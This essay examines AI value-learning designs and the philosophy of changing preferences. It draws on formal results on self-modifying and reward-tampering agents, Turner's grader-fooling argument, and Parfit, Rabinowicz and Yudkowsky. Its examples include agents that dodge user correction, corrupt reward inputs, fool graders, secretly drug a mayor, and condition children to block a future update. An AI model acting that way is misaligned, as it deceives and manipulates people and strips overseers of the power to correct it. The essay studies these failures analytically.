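Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formally proved the point about an agent's own goals. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its utility function for the next step, and it can choose any function. The model deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do, because an agent that declines every such opportunity will also decline when it has fewer.

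Write $u_t$ for the agent's utility function at step $t$, and $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$. The paper compares three rules for valuing an action. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have by then:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right].$$

Ignorant and realistic agents score every future step by the function they have now:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right].$$

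The ignorant agent expects to keep acting as it does now even if it rewrites itself, while the realistic agent expects its altered self to act on the altered utility function.

The paper illustrates these rules with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. To use invented numbers, let $\gamma = 0.9$, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Suppose that playing well gives an average utility of 0.5 per step, and that an agent that has stopped caring about chess would average 0.1 by the original utility function.

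| Agent | Value of playing on unaltered | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. More generally, Theorem 14 shows that always installing the constant function 1 is optimal for such an agent. Utilities cannot exceed 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this one reaches that limit. Everitt and colleagues worry most about an agent that alters itself and then cares only about surviving to enjoy the result.

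Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent's choice of self-modification makes no difference to the value it computes, provided that the policies it might adopt do not depend on past modifications. The agent therefore has no motive to rewrite itself, but it also has no motive to avoid doing so by accident, which could have arbitrarily bad consequences.

The realistic agent declines. By Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal by $u_1$, then every later policy it gives itself also acts optimally by $u_1$. To prove this, suppose an agent that has acted optimally so far is about to adopt a successor policy that would act worse, by $u_1$, after some observation. The model gives every possible observation a positive probability, so adopting this policy would give a lower expected total than keeping the original one. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at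 each later step.

Theorem 16 is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result, which assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as it still acts equally well by the original utility function. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, and an altered policy might behave badly in others.

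The theorem also assumes modification independence, which means that the agent's utility functions and predictions depend on what happens in the world and not on which modifications the agent has made. The agent must also know what its modifications will do. The theorem does not cover tampering with the input to the utility function. A realistic chess agent keeps its original goal, but it might still corrupt the chess program to make it report wins.

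The hedonistic agent has a moving evaluator and the realistic agent a fixed one, though in both cases the evaluator is the agent's own utility function rather than people's values. The ignorant agent shows that a fixed evaluator isn't enough by itself. Suppose the river AI considers a cheap water treatment that would also make the villagers listless. If the AI scores futures by the villagers' present values but assumes that they will go on maintaining the filters as usual, it will see nothing wrong with the treatment. It has to predict how the changed villagers would behave, and then score the result by the values they had before the change.

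The theorem doesn't apply to people as it stands, because modification independence fails for them. The villagers care whether someone alters them, apart from any effect on the river. This strengthens the case against the drug, because their objection is part of why they score that future at only 0.1. But it also means the AI's restraint depends on what people object to, whereas the realistic agent keeps its goal without needing any objection to self-modification.

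### Rocks and diamonds

Even a realistic agent has a serious fault, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge: if its first utility function is wrong, it will resist anyone who tries to correct it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), looks at this fault in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and the designers want diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area. Its reward at time $t$ is

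$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where each $\Theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. At the start the settings are wrong, and the agent gets its reward for rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by standing on it.

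A standard reinforcement learner that plays optimally sets both numbers to $+1$ and collects rocks and diamonds alike. The remedy in the paper, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, is current-reward-function optimisation. At each time $k$, the agent scores all future states by the reward function it has at $k$. The sum it maximises changes from

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

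where $S_t$ is the state of the grid at time $t$. The index on $\Theta$ changes in the same way as the history that supplied the values in Hibbard's repair.

What the agent does next depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. The realistic agent takes into account that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds. It avoids the user and gathers rocks, because the correction would be a disaster by its present settings. An agent that plans as though it will keep following its present settings has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended.

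The ignorance that looked like a weakness in the 2016 paper is here what makes the agent correctable. Everitt and colleagues draw the trade-off plainly: the designers must decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. (Neither version says how often an AI should take a fresh reading of people's values, which is a separate question.)

The paper supports these claims with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what can affect what among the agent's actions, the state of the world and the rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. The diagrams can rule out such a reason but can't show that the agent has one, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

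For agents that ignore their own later changes, the result requires that the reward function be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's behaviour, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later settings of the reward function. For agents that foresee their changes, the settings must also carry no information about how the world works. These conditions can fail. For example, an agent whose goals are visible to others might rewrite them to persuade others that it will cooperate.

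### People who stand in the way

People's values are not private in this sense, because they affect how the villagers vote, what they pour into the river and whether they switch the AI off. In the diagrams, a fixed evaluator removes the direct arrow from people's future values to the AI's score, but a longer path remains. The AI's action affects people's values, those values affect their behaviour, and their behaviour affects the state of the river, which the present villagers care about.

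Suppose the mayor opposes the clean-up and has an even chance of stopping it. If the AI leaves him alone, its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6.$$

If the AI secretly drugs the mayor so that he supports the plan, the river is certain to be clean. The present villagers dislike the drugging and rate this future at 0.7, so the AI drugs him. It would leave him alone only if they disliked the drugging enough to rate this future below 0.6.

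Here the AI gains from what the mayor does, not from his later contentment, so any other way of getting the same result would serve it as well. If honest argument would win him over with probability $p$, and he would otherwise certainly block the plan, arguing scores $0.4 + 0.4p$, which beats the drug once $p$ is above 0.75. With a fixed evaluator, the AI also has a reason to alter people only if their behaviour affects the outcome, whereas a moving evaluator gave it a reason to alter every villager whose score it could raise, including a bedridden one who would never affect the river.

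An AI could escape the motive if it ignored the effect of people's values on their behaviour, as the correctable agent in the grid world ignores changes in itself. But it would then mispredict the mayor, the filters and most of what happens in a village. It is easier to leave one's own future corrections out of a plan than to leave out other people. (Where the AI must still find out what the villagers value, it may also gain by influencing the evidence they give, and a fixed reference time doesn't settle that.)

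### Changes that present people want

A fixed evaluator still allows the AI to change people. A villager who is terrified of water might want to lose the fear so that she can swim with her children. She scores the future in which the AI helps her overcome it above the one in which she stays afraid, and her gain falls entirely in the first bracket. Most people have such wishes about their own character, and an AI that served their present values would act on those wishes.

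They also have wishes about other people's characters. Suppose the ninety villagers who want a clean river would be happier still if the ten tannery workers came to love it too, and would raise their score from 0.85 to 0.9. The workers, as they are now, score that future at 0.1. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

against 0.80 for cleaning the river and leaving the workers alone. The AI alters the workers, with every score coming from actual people's present values. Weighting the scores by $\ln(1+x)$ does not save them: the alteration still wins, by 0.587 to 0.584. A more sharply bending curve such as $\ln(1+10x)$ does, with 2.14 for the alteration and 2.18 for leaving them alone. So the protection a minority gets depends on a curve that Hibbard leaves to the designers.

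Hibbard writes that he cannot prove that his agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues for two limits on what could go wrong. He reasons that no unintended action will cause human extinction, because the agent's actions must raise its utility and every sane person gives extinction almost the lowest possible value. By the same reasoning, he concludes that the agent will do nothing that a large majority of people abhor. The tannery workers are not a large majority, so the second limit would not protect them even if the argument is sound.

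The argument about extinction is also weaker than it looks, because the agent maximises an expected value. Suppose a project would raise everyone's score from 0.8 to 0.9, but has a one in a hundred chance of killing them all. If extinction scores 0, the project's expected score is $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$, which is higher than 0.8, so the AI goes ahead. The low value people give to extinction makes the AI avoid large risks of it, but not small risks with a large enough benefit. The present villagers might well object to such a gamble, but Hibbard's formula only uses their ratings of individual finished futures.

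### Futures that only look good

Hibbard acknowledges two problems with the ratings themselves. Human values don't meet the formal conditions for a utility function, and the modelled person only sees and hears the future instead of living it. The second problem grows with the power of the search. Let $S(w)$ be the rating that the simulated Ruth gives after exploring $w$, and write

$$S(w) = V(w, j_0) + e(w),$$

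where $e(w)$ is her error. The AI picks the future with the highest $S$. If it compares a few ordinary futures, their errors will probably be small and the best-rated one will probably be good. If it searches through an enormous number, it will find some whose scores come mainly from $e$.

The error can arise because Ruth misses something during her short visit. A future in which the tannery pumps its waste into the ground beneath the village might look exactly like one with a clean river. It can also arise because she changes her mind during the visit for bad reasons. The future village could contain speeches, music or arguments that would win over a visitor from the present, whatever the village was like. The evaluator is then $j_0$ as altered by a visit to $w$, and each candidate future alters her differently. The second bracket therefore reappears inside the simulation, although nobody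 has changed the real Ruth.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, rejects any design in which an AI proposes plans in order to get high marks from a grader. An AI that does this well will look for anything that earns a high mark, including inputs that fool the grader. This remains true even if the AI can't change the grader. For example, an AI might be told to choose the plan that Albert Einstein would rate most highly after long thought. It couldn't drug Einstein to change his judgment, but it would still search for the plan that would most impress him.

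Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. Both may have slightly wrong ideas of hard work, but only the second has a reason to look for mistakes in his mother's judgement, because he gains from any trick that would deceive her. Turner recommends giving an AI values of the first kind, and having it consider a few sensible plans instead of searching for the highest-rated one. He accepts that a grader could in principle be safe to maximise, and that fooling one is a much smaller worry where the AI has only a few simple actions to choose from. But he doubts that anyone could build a grader that can't be fooled by any plan a very capable AI might find.

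Critics reply that strong selection is dangerous whenever its target is slightly wrong, whatever form the target takes. An AI may deceive its grader, but training that instils values directly may instil the wrong ones, and a child who cares about a subtly mistaken idea of hard work will pursue it just as vigorously. Choosing between the designs requires comparing these two dangers, so the risk of deception is not enough to settle the choice. Critics also doubt that considering only two or three plans is safe, since something had to select those plans from all the others. And some tasks may need a thorough search over a model of the world, because there is no existing behaviour to copy and no easy way to practise.

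A small calculation shows how much depends on the search. Suppose one future in a million is a showpiece that the simulated Ruth would rate at 0.97 though it is really worth 0.1 to her, and that she rates all the others correctly, at 0.8 or less. If the AI examines $n$ futures drawn at random, the probability that it meets at least one showpiece is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

The chance that the AI finds at least one showpiece is about 0.1 per cent if it considers a thousand futures, about 63 per cent for a million, and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. If it finds one, it chooses it. These figures assume that the futures are drawn at random. The critics' point about selection applies to that assumption, because a planner that has learned what impresses Ruth could propose a showpiece among its first three suggestions.

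Hibbard's agent is at the dangerous end of this range because, in his equations, it chooses the best action by considering every future its model can produce. Even if the simulated villagers rated almost all futures correctly, that would not be enough to make the agent safe. They would have to rate no bad future above the best good one, including futures that no person would have thought to show them.

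## Does changing what people value change what is good?

An AI scored by a fixed evaluator gains nothing by making people easier to please. If the drugged villagers would really be better off, this scoring rule is flawed because it stops the AI from helping them. Philosophers have debated a closely related problem without reference to AI, as a question about what makes anything good.

### Getting what one wants, and the thing one wants

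Preference utilitarianism is the theory that what is good depends on what people want for its own sake, and that everyone's wants count. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two readings of it. On the satisfaction reading, it is good that people get what they want, whatever that is. On the object reading, the things they want are good. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading and Rabinowicz the object reading.

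Suppose people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter statement of his side in Swedish, asks whether the good thing is that these people get their wish (the satisfaction reading) or that the forest survives (the object reading). Both readings favour saving the forest as long as people care about it, but they differ about a world in which nobody does. The forest's survival would have no value there on the satisfaction reading, but it could on the object reading, because actual people may want the forest to survive even in a world whose inhabitants are indifferent to it.

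The two readings correspond to the two rules an AI could follow. On the satisfaction reading, as McNaughton and Garrard (1996) explain in a commentary on the joint paper, what matters in any world is that the beings in it have their preferences satisfied. This is the moving evaluator, $V(w, j(w))$. On the object reading, preferences in the actual world determine what is valuable in every world, much as $j_0$ scores every future.

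However, the match with the fixed evaluator is looser than it looks, because Rabinowicz contrasts actual people with merely possible ones, whereas $j_0$ is people at a particular time. If the AI drugs the villagers, their new taste for a dirty river becomes as actual as the old taste was, and it favours what the AI did. If the AI cleans the river instead, the villagers keep their old taste, which favours the cleaning. Either choice could therefore be right, once made, under a rule that counted all actual preferences, including later ones, so the rule would give the AI little help in choosing. To rule out the drug, the object reading must specify the time of the preferences that count, as well as the world.

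Rabinowicz's case for the object reading begins with what moves people to act. Suppose someone wants to understand relativity theory out of pure curiosity, and nobody else is affected. On the object reading, the valuable thing is understanding the theory, which is what she wants. On the satisfaction reading, it is the fulfilment of her wish, which she may not care about. Her wish to understand relativity isn't conditional on her continuing to have that wish. Rabinowicz adds a point that Joseph Butler made against hedonism in the eighteenth century. If people wanted only to have their wants satisfied, they would have no wants to satisfy. The satisfaction reading depends on people's attachments to forests and rivers, but on that reading the forests and rivers have no value of their own.

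This is a good account of what wanting is like, but it doesn't show what makes a life go well. A parent might want a child to have what the child wants without sharing the child's enthusiasms. McNaughton and Garrard point out that utilitarians ask how well sentient beings fare, and that on the object reading even a world with no sentient beings could be valuable if actual people preferred it. Van Roojen (1996), in another commentary, agrees that the view can recommend "decidedly anti-utilitarian choices". Rabinowicz claims only that if preference utilitarianism is reasonable at all, the object reading is the more reasonable version.

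The readings may apply to different questions. One is whether the altered future is good for the altered villagers. This question is about their welfare, and the satisfaction reading is a natural way to answer it. Another is whether to bring that future about, which also concerns the river and what the present villagers want for themselves and their children. Someone can think the future would be good for the altered villagers and still oppose bringing it about.

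### Preferences about later preferences

R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), classified preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. Ruth's preferences today about her life in five years are now-for-then preferences. Those she will have in five years about her life at that time are then-for-then preferences. Ruth expressed a now-for-then preference when she scored the lasting city job at 0.6. She would express a then-for-then preference if she scored it at 0.9 after settling in.

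Hare thought that a prudent person gives overriding weight to satisfying the preferences she has now about the present and the preferences she will have later about that later time. This is sensible advice for someone tempted to skip the dentist, because the toothache will come whether or not she cares about it now. It is much less obviously sensible when her choice determines which preferences she will have. It then gives her a reason to acquire preferences that are easy to satisfy, which is how the moving evaluator came to favour the drug.

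Some now-for-then preferences (present preferences about a later time) depend on what the person will prefer then. If Ruth orders food today for a party in five years, she probably wants whatever she will like by then. Derek Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence, because the person wants them fulfilled only if she still has them when the time comes. Other desires are unconditional. Ruth wants her children to be safe in five years even if she has stopped caring about them.

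So a fixed evaluator can give some weight to later satisfaction, if present people do. Let $\lambda$ be the share of weight that the present villagers put on being content later, by whatever standards they then have. Suppose that they see no other merit in the drugged future. Their score for it is

$$V(w', j_0) = (1-\lambda)\times 0 + \lambda \times 0.99.$$

The score of 0.1 that they gave the drug earlier corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.1. A clean river scores 0.8 either way, so they would prefer the drug only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.81. If $\lambda$ were 1, the fixed and moving evaluators would give the same scores. The fixed evaluator protects people's attachments only to the extent that people want them honoured even after losing them.

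Economists and philosophers sometimes handle this with extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences to have in it. Ruth might rank "city life, as a city-lover" above or below "village life, as I am". Voorhoeve argues that a measure of welfare should use extended preferences because having the preferences one wants to have matters a great deal in human life. But extended preferences can change too. The drug could make the villagers love the dirty river and also be glad to be people who love it. Voorhoeve finds that this creates great difficulties for the measure, and that scoring the change by the later preferences does not adequately represent the individual.

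### Parfit's addiction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a case in which someone creates a desire in order to satisfy it. Parfit offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He will give you all the drug you need. The injections have no other effects, and you will otherwise spend your days as you do now.

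Parfit uses the case against summative theories, which measure how well a life goes by adding up the fulfilment of all the desires in it. Suppose that each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and you always satisfy it. Against this, you have a standing wish to be cured, which counts for 2 a day, and you had an original wish not to become an addict, which counts for 400. The sum after $n$ days is

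$$10n - 2n - 400,$$

so the addiction becomes a net benefit after fifty days and goes on improving your life for as long as you live. Almost nobody would accept the offer on these terms.

Parfit's alternative is a global theory, which counts only preferences about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, however many mornings the addicted life contains. The daily desires don't count, because each concerns only the next injection.

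The global theory deals well with this case, but Parfit's addict always regrets the addiction, so he has the same global preference before and after the injection. The villagers altered by the river drug have no regrets, and if asked to compare their whole lives, they would choose the one with the dirty river. Richard Arneson has described a similar pill. He imagines that he is married, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and it would raise his satisfaction over his lifetime. After taking it, he would have a global preference for his new life.

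Parfit's argument therefore succeeds against views that add up desires regardless of what they are about. It doesn't show whose global preferences should count when the change alters those too. John Rawls objected to the attitude that would make Arneson's pill attractive. He called people who would give up any attachment for greater satisfaction "bare persons", with no convictions or loyalties that are really their own. The objection is powerful for anyone who has attachments and wants to keep them, but a person who cared only about satisfaction could take the pill without inconsistency.

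### "What we actually value"

Some philosophers define value by people's responses but deny that changing the responses would change what is valuable. Their argument relies on a point about how words refer, which Rabinowicz explains with an analogy from Krister Bykvist. Suppose an umbrella is one metre long, and people once fixed the length of a metre by a standard bar in Paris. If the bar had been longer, people would have called the umbrella shorter than a metre. But the umbrella would have been the same length, and that length is what "one metre" means in the language we actually speak. Saul Kripke called a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation a rigid designator.

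"What we actually value" can work in the same way. Our preferences determine which things the phrase picks out, even when we apply it to situations in which people have other preferences. In a world where people don't care about forests, forests are still among the things *we* value. Rabinowicz thinks intrinsic value has to work like this. If the forest's value changed with people's tastes, it would depend on something outside the forest, and so wouldn't be intrinsic.

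The difference is easiest to see in the river example. The table uses the earlier scores for the present villagers and for villagers altered to like a dirty river.

| Whose values do the scoring | Clean river, villagers unaltered | Dirty river, villagers altered |
|---|---|---|
| The villagers as they are | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The altered villagers | 0.2 | 0.99 |

Under the rigid reading, both scores come from the same row, so the present villagers compare 0.8 with 0.1. If "what we value" can change with the people in each world, the comparison is between 0.8 in the top row and 0.99 in the bottom row. Neither group makes that comparison by its own values, since the present villagers score the altered future at 0.1 and the altered villagers score the clean river at 0.2.

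Philosophers dispute whether ordinary words for value are rigid. In a paper first published in 1989, David Lewis proposed that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions for judging them. Summarising the theory in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), he writes that it does "not quite" imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, "but it comes too close for comfort."

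López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, defends a version of Lewis's theory that accepts the implication. By "we" he means people whose dispositions match the speaker's, whatever those dispositions would be in the situation under discussion. His easiest example is humour. *The Simpsons* is funny, but if everyone's sense of humour changed completely, most people would say that it was no longer funny. López de Sa thinks "good" works the same way. He supposes that a certain lie told to him is good because he would value it on reflection. If he had stricter views about lying, he judges, the lie would not be good.

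López de Sa also argues from motivation. Part of the idea of goodness seems to be that people who reflected properly on something good would want it, barring weakness of will. If "good" is rigid, this fails for the altered villagers, because a clean river would be good even though they could reflect on it for ever without wanting it. Rabinowicz drew the opposite lesson from the link between value and motivation, but he required the link to hold only for people as they actually are, whereas López de Sa requires it in every possible situation.

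López de Sa concedes that his considerations do not refute his opponents, since they rest on intuitions that his opponents may not share. But his opponents' view does little to justify giving the villagers the river drug. Even if the dirty river would be good once the villagers liked it, it doesn't follow that they have a reason now to start liking it. Similarly, an unfunny comedian could become funny if everyone's sense of humour changed, but his audience would still have no reason to change theirs for his sake.

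### The murder pill

If someone offered you a pill that would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret, you should not conclude that the pill is great because the murders will be all right once you have taken it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses this case to explain Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means. Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, wants to explain how rightness can be related to human minds without changing whenever something changes those minds.

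Suppose there are six apples on a table. Their number is the result of applying a procedure, counting, to the state of the table. A pill that made you see seven apples wouldn't add another one. If human history had gone differently, our brains might have applied some other procedure to the table, but there would still have been six apples.

On Yudkowsky's account, "right" also refers to the result of a procedure, though a far more complicated one. The result is what a person would conclude, starting from their values at a particular moment, if they had more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and a better understanding of themselves. (Using this procedure to give an AI its goals is a separate proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition.) A person can be wrong about the result, just as they can miscount. But the result depends on the mind they have now, so if they imagine themselves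 after taking the pill, they shouldn't rerun the procedure on the altered brain to work out what would be right. Their altered self would want to do something other than what is right.

This succeeds as an argument about whether to take the pill. Nobody has a reason to adopt a murderous outlook merely because they would approve of it once they had it, and a theory of value that implied otherwise would be hard to believe. But the argument assumes that the pill works by tampering. If the pill made you see a fact or valid argument you had overlooked, your new opinion might be an improvement. Arbital's version of the procedure therefore needs a way to tell valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. It also takes that standard from the person, by asking which kinds of persuasion they would endorse.

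Much of the force of the murder pill example also comes from the harm to the children. A moving evaluator that counted everybody would include that harm, whatever the murderer came to think. Suppose instead that the pill makes you like olives. Olives then become a good thing to put on your plate, and it would be odd to say that you now want something other than what is good for you. The present self's authority is strongest over things it values unconditionally and weakest over matters of taste. Whether the river drug is more like the murder pill or the olive pill depends on what the villagers care about. If they only mind the smell, a drug that stops them minding might be an easy solution. If they care about the fish, or want their grandchildren to be able to swim there, the drug would not solve the problem.

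Arbital acknowledges that Yudkowsky's account conflicts with many people's sense that a valid moral argument should persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake. An agent that wants only to make paperclips may reason without error and still not be persuaded by any argument against murder. Arbital concludes that this agent doesn't disagree with us about what is right, because it is following a different procedure and isn't trying to work out what is right.

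### Other people's starting points

An altered villager can use the same argument. If he is offered an antidote that would make him want a clean river again, he should judge it by his current values, even though he would be glad afterwards to have taken it. In the bottom row of the table, refusing scores 0.99 and taking it scores 0.2, so he should refuse. By this argument, each person should resist being changed, whatever values they start with. The argument gives no reason to think that the present villagers' row is better than any other.

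Michael Smith (1989) presses this point in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, written for the same symposium as Lewis's paper. A person who cares about justice might say that he can't seriously consider giving up that concern, because he dislikes himself even in possible worlds where he lacks it. Smith finds this unsatisfying, because in one of those worlds the person dislikes his actual self for not being selfish. Each attitude looks peculiar beside the other, and being the actual one doesn't make an attitude any less arbitrary. A justification would help, he thinks. If anyone who reasons properly must see some point in relieving another person's pain, then a drug that removed this concern would cause a mistake, and we wouldn't need to appeal to whose values came first. Smith grants that there may be no such principles of reason.

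Van Roojen turns a similar worry into a dilemma. It isn't plausible that raw preferences settle what is valuable, so a defender of the object reading will appeal to the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned well. If everyone, actual or possible, would agree under those conditions, there is no need to restrict attention to actual people. If they would disagree, the restriction is unwarranted, and we should accept that value is relative to a starting point.

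Rabinowicz largely accepts that relativity. He allows that treating a different world as the actual one would give a different list of valuable things. Each list then applies to every world, including those whose inhabitants would reject it. He uses his own world's list because he sees no reason to care about points of view that nobody has. We don't grieve over horrors in merely possible worlds either. He adds that if we had to consider every possible point of view, they might well cancel out. He admits that the preference for what is actual may have no further justification.

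The reply is reasonable for points of view that will never exist, but weaker for actual people who disagree. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories that define value by "our" responses, because we may not all respond alike. The ten tannery workers and the other ninety villagers are already in different rows, and telling each of them to stay there doesn't settle what to do about the river.

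Fixing on present values can also favour the values of one era. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence what to aim at, and they choose personal virtues that include a glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to let the Greeks do better, since they might have thought differently with more knowledge and argument. But it starts from Greek minds and isn't guaranteed to arrive at our values. The rigid reading gives a reason to protect present values from tampering, but it can't show that they are better than other values.

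### When the altered people exist

So far, the altered villagers have been hypothetical. Now suppose the drug has leaked into the water by accident. The villagers love the dirty river and score it at 0.99, and they would score a clean one at 0.2. An AI that still scored futures by the villagers' values from before the accident would clean the river, even though nobody alive would want it to and every villager's score would fall by 0.79.

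This is the best argument for counting the satisfaction of altered people. Their contentment is as real as anyone's, and so is the distress that cleaning the river would cause. Van Roojen suggests that a benevolent person in a world of people with different desires would want for them what they want, because those things would make up their good. Once the villagers have changed, it is hard to see why benevolence should require anything else. (The present villagers might still have wanted their river cleaned after such an accident, as people want others to honour their wills, but that is a claim against the living, and most people would limit it.)

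Some would go further and change people to satisfy them. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Alexandra Zinke observes that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. She argues that changing the preference sometimes seems morally right, though she also sees limits to it. A man who has spent ten years longing for a happily married woman might be better off without the longing, even if he can't bring himself to want to lose it.

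The accident shows that altered people have claims once they exist, but not that anyone has a reason to create them. In an example from Christoph Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her wish comes true immediately, but Fehige thinks we have done her no good. On his view, a frustrated preference is bad, but having a satisfied preference is no better than never having had it.

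Jan Narveson made the corresponding claim about people in 1973: morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Applied to preferences, the idea explains much of the discussion above. The addict gains nothing from ten thousand satisfied cravings, but if the supplies run out, the craving hurts and someone should find him another dose. The villagers have a strong claim to keep their dirty river after the accident, though their possible future satisfaction was no reason to drug them beforehand.

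The idea alone doesn't rule out the drug. Suppose each villager's wish for a clean river has a strength of 10, a frustrated wish subtracts its strength from the total, and a satisfied wish adds nothing. Doing nothing then scores −10 per villager, and cleaning the river scores 0. The drug replaces the old wish with a new one that the dirty river satisfies. If the old wish stops counting once it is gone, the drug also scores 0, and it beats cleaning if cleaning causes anyone the slightest inconvenience. To rank the drug below cleaning, the theory has to add that a wish people hold when the AI decides still counts after the AI has erased it. The drug then scores −10, the same as doing nothing.

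With that addition, the view agrees with the fixed evaluator about the drug. It also counts the frustration of preferences that people acquire later, which the fixed evaluator does only if present people care about it. But if satisfied preferences never add anything, having a child whose life will be wonderful except for one small disappointment is slightly worse than having no child. On this view, it is also hard to explain why it is good for parents to teach a child to love music. Defenders can say that the child was already disposed to enjoy music, so the parents only brought out an existing preference. But the villagers were also disposed to enjoy a dirty river, given the drug, so defenders need a way to tell these dispositions apart.

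### Preferences that have already adapted

People also change their preferences to fit what they can get, without anyone planning it. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he didn't want them. In Elster's account, this adaptation happens unconsciously, as a way of relieving frustration. He contrasts it with deliberately shaping one's own desires, for example by setting out to want less. Elster denies that the fox's contentment justifies leaving him without grapes.

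Amartya Sen argued that measuring welfare by satisfied desires can make severe deprivation look mild, because people who have lived with it often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and had no prospect of promotion. Jayamma did not complain, because she saw this as how things were. Sen and Nussbaum take such cases as a reason to ask what people are able to do and to be, as well as how satisfied they are.

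These cases count heavily against a moving evaluator, which would give an AI credit for changing the fox's mind. But they also count against a fixed one. Suppose the villagers have lived beside the polluted river for so long that they no longer mind it much, and score it at 0.75. They would score a clean river at 0.8, minus 0.1 for the disruption of cleaning it. Since 0.7 is less than 0.75, the AI leaves the river dirty. It has changed nobody, and it has used the values that actual people hold. But the tannery had changed those values before the reference time, and the fixed evaluator treats the result as the villagers' own view.

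Anyone who objects to this outcome has to appeal to something other than what the villagers now want. Elster looks at how their preferences arose, while Nussbaum compares people's lives with a list of central human capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to live in relation to nature. Yudkowsky's procedure might also help if the villagers would want more after learning what other rivers are like. Each approach gives someone a standard for overruling what people say they want, and each can go wrong. An outsider may mistake a settled way of life for resignation. Jayamma may have known exactly what she was missing and judged, correctly, that she would lose her job if she complained.

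## Whose values count when people change anyway?

The tannery changed what the villagers wanted before the AI read their values, and those values will keep changing even if no AI tries to alter them. Children grow up, adults learn things and change their minds, and everyone on the list eventually dies. A fixed evaluator doesn't account for any of this. If an AI read the villagers' values once and used that reading for a century, it would be managing the river to suit people who were no longer alive.

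### Hibbard's updating dilemma

Hibbard asks whether the acting agent should relearn people's values as they evolve and redefine its utility function to match. He accepts that changing the function is risky, but he thinks a function that poorly matches humanity's values is a bigger risk. He expects people to make themselves richer, more intelligent and better educated, and to regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems still ran the world by the values people used to hold. He concludes that the agent must periodically redefine its utility function.

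Hibbard's periodic redefinition of the utility function seems to conflict with his own proof that an agent will not choose to replace its utility function. He replies that the proof covers only redefinitions the agent chooses because they score well by its current function. He would write the periodic redefinition into the agent's design, so that it happens whether or not the current function favours it.

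But an official can try to rig the next election, and the AI may have a similar motive. Suppose the villagers score a clean, free-flowing river at 0.8 and a dammed one at 0.3. The AI predicts that their children will grow up wanting a boating lake, and that after the next update it will build the dam for them. If the periods before and after the update count equally, leaving the children alone is worth $(0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55$ by the present function. Lessons that put the children off boating might lower the score by 0.05 in both periods but save the river. That option is worth 0.75, so the AI gives the lessons.

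The AI could instead score the period after the update by the values people will have then, but the standard it uses would again change as people change. So an AI that looks past the next update has a reason to stop people changing if it uses their present values, and a reason to change them if it uses their future ones.

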